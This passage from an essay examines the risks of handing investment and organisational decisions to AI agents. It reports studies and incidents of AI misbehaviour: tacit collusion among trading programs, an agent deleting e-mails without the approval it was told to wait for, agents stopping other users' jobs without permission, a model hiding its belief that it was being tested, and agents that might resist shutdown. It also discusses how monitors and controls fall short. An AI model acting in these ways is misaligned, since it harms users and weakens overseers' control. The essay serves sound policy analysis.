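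Colliander cites research, first reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which AI models built investment strategies. The models tended to pick a few highly valued companies that were often in the news, and they did not beat passive benchmarks. This failure is more informative than a success would have been, because any leak from the training data should have helped the models.

There is also reason to doubt that most users will beat the market. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) says that most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or underperform. Sharpe's arithmetic still applies if all these traders use agents, because one active investor can beat the market only if another does worse than the market. A much better model might help its first users, but hedge funds can buy the same model and combine it with better data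 and faster connections.

Costs make this harder for small accounts. Robinhood sells extra data for its agents for $5 to $30 a month after a free trial. On a $2,000 account, a $10 subscription costs 6% of the balance a year, and a $30 subscription costs 18%. Robinhood also charges for using the models, although one of OpenAI's cheaper ones is free until the end of 2026.

An agent could still be useful for routine work, such as keeping 80% of an investor's money in a cheap share index fund and 20% in bonds. This is what a robo-adviser does, and the investor may well benefit from regular rebalancing, but she doesn't need a tool made for active traders to get it.

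### Programs that learn not to compete

If AI traders did have valuable information, they might also learn to exploit it together. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which a few informed traders were programs that learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they earned more than they would have by competing.

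An example shows what they stood to gain. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, and each earns $4 a share, or $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18,000. The extra profit comes at the expense of whoever sells to them, and the price ends up $6 below the share's true value instead of $4.

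A trader who cheats by buying 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000 earns $20,250, which is $2,250 more than by holding back. But if the other trader notices the higher price and competes fully for the next two rounds, the cheat earns $2,000 less in each than by holding back. A program can learn to hold back for this reason, and Dou and colleagues call this a price-trigger strategy. It works only if other people's trades don't move the price much, because otherwise a trader can't tell who caused a jump in the price.

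The second mechanism needs no threat. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is and mostly repeats the best one so far. If a large order happens to lose money because of someone else's trade, the program lowers its estimate for large orders and may stop trying them. Once it stops, it gets no new results that would correct the estimate. When all the programs learn this way, they trade too cautiously and make more money as a result. This can happen even in noisy markets where threats would fail.

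In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argued that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves found no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair complaint about the word, but the harm to other traders remains. Regulators would also struggle to respond, since there would be no messages or meetings to use as evidence.

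The results don't apply directly to Robinhood's customers. The simulated traders were simple learning programs rather than language models, they played the same game over and over, and each was large enough to move the price, which a customer with $2,000 can't do. The risk is more relevant to big trading firms whose programs trade in the same markets every day.

### Many agents making the same trade

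Small accounts can still move prices if their agents all do the same thing, a risk the congressional letter raised. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 10% chance of selling because of a false rumour. If they make their mistakes independently, about 100 will sell, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If they all run on the same model and read the same news, the average is still 100, but there might be a 10% chance of a rush in which nearly all of them sell.

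Colliander compares this to August 2007, when the trades of quantitative funds, which had seemed independent, moved together under pressure. Agents still trade too little to have that effect on the whole American market. Robinhood's customers had made $1.6 billion of trades through agents in total, whereas portfolio insurers were managing at least $60 billion before the 1987 crash.

Small companies are more exposed. If 10,000 agents respond to the request for little-known AI suppliers by putting $500 each into the same company, they will buy $5 million of its shares, which could be more than normally trades in a day. Someone who already owned the shares could try to cause this by planting favourable stories where the agents look for news. The letter asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or on hidden instructions in the text they read. In its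 2026 oversight report, FINRA noted an increase in fraud involving small listed companies, though it did not blame AI agents.

### An investment committee made of agents

Large institutions such as pension funds and endowments are considering handing over a different kind of decision, which is how much to hold in shares, bonds and other broad types of investment. They have to decide this first, and it usually matters more than which individual shares they choose. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) designed a system of 44 specialised agents to do this work.

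Some agents forecast the return and risk of each type of investment. Others turn the forecasts into portfolios using 21 competing methods, and the agents then criticise and vote on one another's results. A researcher agent proposes methods that the system doesn't yet use. A "meta agent" compares old forecasts with what happened and rewrites the other agents' code and prompts to improve them.

The institution writes an investment policy statement, the document that already sets the aims and limits for human managers, and the agents must work within it. The system then produces a recommended allocation and a memo for the board to review. This is close to what Britain's Trustee Act requires when trustees hire a manager, except that here the board also reviews the result before anyone invests the money.

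A policy statement can still leave the agents a lot of discretion. If it lets a $1 billion fund hold between 40% and 60% in shares, the agents' recommendation can determine whether $200 million goes into shares. If share prices fell by 30%, the fund would lose $60 million more at the top of the range than at the bottom. The board can reject the recommendation, but it would need its own analysis to know when to do so, and the system has already narrowed 21 methods to one proposal.

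The agents' votes are also weaker evidence than the votes of 44 independent experts. If the agents run on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes and approve one another's. Ang and colleagues all founded companies in this field, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

The meta agent raises the hardest question about control. It has only a few years of results to learn from, so it may rewrite a good forecasting method after a run of bad luck. Its changes also affect how the system reaches every later recommendation, even though the policy statement stays the same. A board that wanted to keep writing the rules would have to review those changes as well as the final allocation.

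## What this history implies for more capable AI

A lender in 1958 could read its whole scorecard, while the board of a fund that relies on self-improving AI agents would have to keep checking how the agents rewrite their own methods. Whether the older cases help us understand such systems depends partly on what those cases show about control, which people can reasonably interpret in three ways.

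### A service that principals can leave

On the most favourable reading, principals delegate because it works, and they stop delegating if it no longer does. Index funds are the best example, since they cost less than active funds and have usually outperformed most of them. Computers also made trading cheaper, and default funds gave many workers a better mix of investments. These investors and workers gained without controlling the individual decisions, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

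Clients could also quickly take business away from delegates who disappointed them. Pension funds and other clients cut their use of portfolio insurance by about two-thirds within three months of the 1987 crash.

Mortgage lenders are the main counterexample. They could not drop the FICO score while their two biggest customers relied on it, and three decades later the industry is still preparing to replace it. Borrowers never chose it. Leaving also protects people only when they can see the harm and would gain by leaving. The pension funds left after they had lost money. Schwab's robo-advice clients thought the firm kept so much of their money in cash for their benefit. A saver who changes funds over a shareholder vote gains almost nothing.

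### Control by the firms that write the rules

Critics can accept all these gains and still object to who ended up with the power. Those who delegated decisions nearly always kept their legal rights, but the firms that owned the systems decided whatever the contracts left open. Freddie Mac could change the decisions of every lender that used Loan Prospector by changing one formula. Nasdaq's new entry rule made savers part-owners of SpaceX within a month of its listing. Three fund managers came to cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies, although their customers mostly wanted cheap funds.

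More capable AI could concentrate control further. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that the difficulty of coordinating people has always limited how large a firm can grow. But AI agents can pass information to one another almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh that the paper cites, falling coordination costs can abruptly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms, each operating in many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power or harm consumers.

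The firms that wrote the rules in the past were less free than this account suggests. Index providers seem to stay close to what big fund managers will accept, and Fannie Mae had to follow Freddie Mac in using credit scores. On the worst day of the 1987 crash, the firm that had invented portfolio insurance could sell no more than a third of what its own rule required.

### Control that nobody holds

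In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI systems take over those roles one by one, each replacement may make sense for whoever makes it, while people as a whole lose the ability to steer economies and governments. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or any company ending up in charge.

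The 1987 crash is the closest historical case. Clients could stop their own programs but nobody else's, and the exchanges acted without a common plan. In May 2010 many market makers paused their systems, each for a good reason, which left some shares with almost no buyers. By 2006 no single company could tighten lending standards across the American mortgage market.

Economic theory allows for a much more extreme version. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either consumer goods or more machines. If the market can't perfectly distinguish normal machines from "mutants" that multiply faster, the mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows that prices alone don't necessarily prevent this outcome, but it doesn't show that it is likely.

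In the financial cases, somebody always regained control. A five-second pause steadied the futures market in 2010, and exchanges agreed on trading halts within a year of the 1987 crash. But these cases can't test Kulveit and colleagues' main claim, because lenders still needed borrowers and funds still needed savers even after automation replaced many loan officers and floor brokers.

Each of the three readings is accurate for different decisions. Savers have a lot of control over index fund fees, which they can see and easily avoid. They have much less control over which companies enter the index, because everyone who wants the standard list must accept the provider's rules. When many systems react to one another within seconds, even the people who wrote the rules may be unable to control the result. A capable AI agent could create all three situations at once by giving its user a cheap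 service, running on one company's model, and trading against millions of copies of itself.

### How capable AI differs from earlier systems

Anyone who knew the formula for portfolio insurance could work out roughly what it would sell. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its aims come from training. Developers reward outputs that score well, and Hadfield and Koh compare the scoring to an incomplete contract, since it can't cover every situation. They write that AI agents are optimisers but that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code. After this training, the model suggested hiring an assassin when a user complained about a spouse.

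Machine-learned credit models already had no rule that a manager could edit, but they only estimate risk. An AI agent also decides how to pursue a goal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) discusses a test in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should check back, or whether it may enlist other agents. The law normally lets a human agent appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if the principal seems to have consented.

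Each additional agent in a chain of delegates may misread the goal. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, measures the divergence in the chain as the sum of the divergences at each step. Suppose a saver wants 40% of her money in shares, her agent reads her instructions as 45%, and its subagent reads them as 52%. Neither error is large, but together they put her 12 percentage points over her target. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.

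A scorecard also couldn't argue with the loan officer, but an AI agent that needs approval can argue for its proposal and answer objections. Its arguments may inform the person whose approval it needs, or merely persuade her.

Earlier systems each did one task, whereas one company's model may soon make loans, pick shares and recommend votes. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent will repeat one another's mistakes. Copies can also interfere with one another without making any obvious mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with nine jobs and two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. When identical agents shared a record of earlier success, all of them chose the larger option in each of 24 trials, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible.

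Capable AI also has some advantages for the principal. It doesn't have to shirk, as Hadfield and Koh note, because developers can in principle train it without a dislike of work. It can explain its choices and answer follow-up questions. It could also watch other delegates, making checks that few savers would ever make themselves. A saver's own agent could read a 40-page index methodology, compare it with last year's, and tell her that her fund may soon have to buy newly listed companies. It could have asked why Schwab's portfolios held so much cash.

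### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation helps a principal only if it reflects how the system reached its decision. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a model's outputs and written reasoning are becoming less useful for checking this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

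Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn a snapshot of the model's activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

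However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward a faithful description. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The tools also need access to the model's internal activity, which a broker's customer doesn't have if the AI company keeps its model private. For now, the best way to check a commercial AI delegate is available mostly to the company that built it.

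### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Principals have traditionally controlled human delegates by paying for good results, watching their work and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that all three methods may fail with AI agents.

A share of the profits motivates a fund manager who wants money, but an AI agent pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue. A developer could train it to value its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that the profit share was supposed to solve. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a profit share can't fix.

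Monitoring is difficult when an agent works faster than people can read. It may be impossible to judge the quality of some decisions, including investment advice, at the time. People also have to supervise systems designed to outperform them, a problem for which Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. Other AI systems could monitor the agent, but they may fail in similar ways, and detecting a problem doesn't stop it.

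Enforcement normally means dismissal, a fine or a damaged reputation. Dismissing an AI agent would mean switching it off, but a business may depend on it too heavily to do that, and some agents might resist. Fines and damage to reputation don't obviously deter software.

This argument is convincing about the software but less so about the company behind it, which can lose money, customers and its licence. The SEC could make Schwab pay even though it could not have punished Schwab's algorithm. Penalties work less well against accidents such as Knight Capital's.

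Making the company pay is also legally difficult, because courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Hadfield and Koh consider two solutions. One is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. The other is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court could seize. If an agent with $2,000 caused a $50,000 loss, the victim would be $48,000 short, so this would work only if the law set a high minimum for assets or required insurance. Registration looks more practical, since it identifies somebody who can pay and can change the system. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents may need licences to work in fields such as finance.

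### One agent for each person, or one for everyone

Giving everyone a separate agent seems a natural way to avoid control by a single company. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when such agents have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, they compared one coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had an agent.

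In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator completed work worth 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents never did anything. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which Opus 5 never did.

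Timing caused much of the trouble when agents arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that no agent could place the order until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule.

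Separate agents don't always do worse than a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that the coordinator had reached without those instructions. When separate agents do worse, it seems to be partly because nobody tells them which needs come first.

Agents can fail together even when they all work for the same user. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents could not meet both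 goals and had to choose which to sacrifice.

One study compared a single AI agent with a team of its copies, one acting as manager and eight as programmers, with about 30 runs of most versions. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points with the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own therefore doesn't reveal how a team of its copies will behave.

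Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across all the models, the single agent had an average advantage of 24 points, which fell to 4 when the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. This explanation fits the news task less well.

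Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the software. Both studies had support from an Anthropic programme. This one tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents might respond differently.

The two studies suggest that spreading control widely can leave nobody responsible for the result. But a single coordinator decides whose request to drop, and whoever runs it gains the power that critics of rule-writers fear. A single coordinator could be worse in a market, where one agent trading for several competing investors would be an obvious way for them to collude.

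Shared rules can sometimes replace a shared decision-maker. In the fourth setting, where users competed to get software changes approved before a deadline, separate Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the official order of priority. The messaging rule for group orders also left every agent in place. Stock exchanges do something similar when they halt trading for everyone without deciding who may buy. Someone still has to write the rule, but a narrow rule that everyone can see gives its writer much less power than a coordinator would have.

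### Remedies with a track record

Automatic limits have the best record because they work even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. A limit that blocked orders would have made Knight Capital's losses far smaller, and Robinhood's separate accounts for AI agents cap most losses in the same way.

A spoken or written instruction is a much weaker safeguard than a limit on what the system can do. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a Meta AI security researcher who told an agent to suggest which e-mails to delete and wait for approval, but the agent deleted e-mails anyway. The mistake would have been harmless if the e-mail service had not given the agent permission to delete anything. Such limits are easy to set for money and orders, but harder for an agent with a vague goal and access to many services.

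A halt mechanism also needs somebody ready to use it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recounts an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Knight's staff had also been slow to disconnect their router.

Duties to explain decisions have helped refused borrowers more than they have helped supervisors. The most useful explanations describe what would have changed the decision, as Europe's highest court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. This approach should also work for language models, because a lender can change one fact in an application, run the model several times and see whether the answer changes, without relying on the model's explanation of its own answer.

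Giving people a choice of settings is less promising. Few of Vanguard's investors have chosen a voting policy, and most people would probably leave an AI agent's settings alone too, so the defaults will matter more than the range of options.

Portability, the ability to take one's records and instructions to another provider, makes a customer's threat to leave more believable. Fair, Isaac gave lenders some portability by scaling its scores so that a number meant the same at each credit bureau. But a lender that changed bureaus still used a FICO score. Similarly, a saver could move her agent's instructions to a new broker and find that the new broker's agent runs on the same model.

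### Certified delegation

A broker that controls access to customers' accounts can block an agent because it is dangerous or because it competes with the broker's own. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares two approaches to who should make that decision. Under platform control, the company that runs the accounts can refuse any agent. Under user control, customers have a right to use the agent they choose.

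Suppose a customer and an agent's developer can create $100 of value by spending $60 to adapt the agent to a broker's system. Under platform control, the broker can wait until they have spent the money and then demand half the value for access. That would leave them with $50, less than they spent, so they don't invest. Economists call this problem hold-up, and the power plant that depended on one coal mine faced a similar one.

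Under user control, users keep the full $100 and gain $40. But if the agent also imposes $30 of security risks on the broker and other customers, everyone together gains only $10. The developer could remove those risks by spending $10 but has no reason to.

Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. The broker must admit any agent that meets a set standard, and it may refuse the rest. The standard would cover matters such as security, record-keeping and the customer's ability to withdraw permission. In the example, the developer spends the extra $10 to qualify, and the total gain rises to $30. (These numbers are invented, and the model itself is more general. Zhang and Xu also describe their own simulations as illustrations, not estimates.)

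The proposal deals well with a broker that uses safety as an excuse to exclude rivals. But it depends heavily on the certifier, who becomes another rule-writer. Before 2008, rating agencies certified mortgage securities. Issuers needed their approval, and investors bore most of the losses. A certificate for an AI agent could also go out of date whenever its developer released a new model. Certifying agents one at a time would not reveal what happens when thousands of copies trade together.

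### A duty of loyalty

A certified agent could still favour its maker. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the companies that develop and deploy AI agents to owe users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers do to their clients, at least in fields such as finance and healthcare. Under their proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent and could not steer users towards their own products at the users' expense. Without the user's agreement, they could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions. They would also need the user's consent before some high-stakes actions.

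The duty would fall on companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Congress would probably have to create the duty, because an agency relationship under existing law requires the principal to control the agent directly, and users of these products often don't. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would bar agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense and require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission.

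Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because a user may never see the options an agent rejected. Lawsuits are also a weak safeguard. If an agent steers a million savers into a fund that costs each of them $20 more a year, the company collects an extra $20 million a year, but hardly anyone will sue over $20. A regulator would have to find the pattern, as the SEC did with Schwab's cash allocations.

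Loyalty is the right remedy for that kind of conflict, but it would have done little about portfolio insurance, where each adviser tried to protect its own client and the clients' combined sales made the crash worse. Kolt argues that loyalty to a single user is too narrow an aim because it ignores harm to everyone else. Loyalty's requirements may also be unclear when one company's agents represent both the buyer and the seller. Asking users for consent before every financial action could also fail, because many will approve without reading. A duty of loyalty therefore needs automatic limits alongside it.

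### The decisions that AI companies hand over last

AI companies are now delegating their own research to AI agents in a familiar order. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, divides the process into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. At Anthropic, AI agents write more than 90% of the code the company adopts, and AI monitors do most of the review. Anthropic's figures imply that people examine about 50 transcripts a week out of at least 50 million on its most-used internal platform.

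Decisions have shifted to AI the least. The report's summary warns that companies are increasingly handing important decisions to AI, but its detailed evidence supports a weaker claim. People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model. In August 2026, AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, but people still supervised that work and approved the results.

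The pressure to delegate the remaining decisions grows as everything else gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend 10 of them making decisions. Halving the decision time saves 5% of the total. If AI agents then do the other 90 days' work in nine, the project takes 19 days, and halving the decision time saves 26%. Mortgage lenders faced a similar pressure during the refinancing boom of 1998.

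There may eventually be a reasonable argument for giving AI the final say. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each person or system in a chain can correct errors or add new ones, and the one with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. A person who corrects 30% of errors and introduces errors into 2% of sound decisions has a ratio of 15. An AI reviewer that corrects 60% and introduces errors into 3% has a ratio of 20, so under this model it should decide after the person. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. It would be a poor guide if the AI reviewer had a hidden aim, or if a rare mistake could be catastrophic.

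Apollo Research proposes that companies publish a list of decisions they will not delegate, such as starting large training runs, deploying models internally and shutting agents down. Similarly, British trustees may hire someone to invest a trust's money but not to decide who receives it. The list would protect executives' formal authority, but their effective control would still depend on whether they could judge the evidence, which other AI agents increasingly produce, summarise and check.
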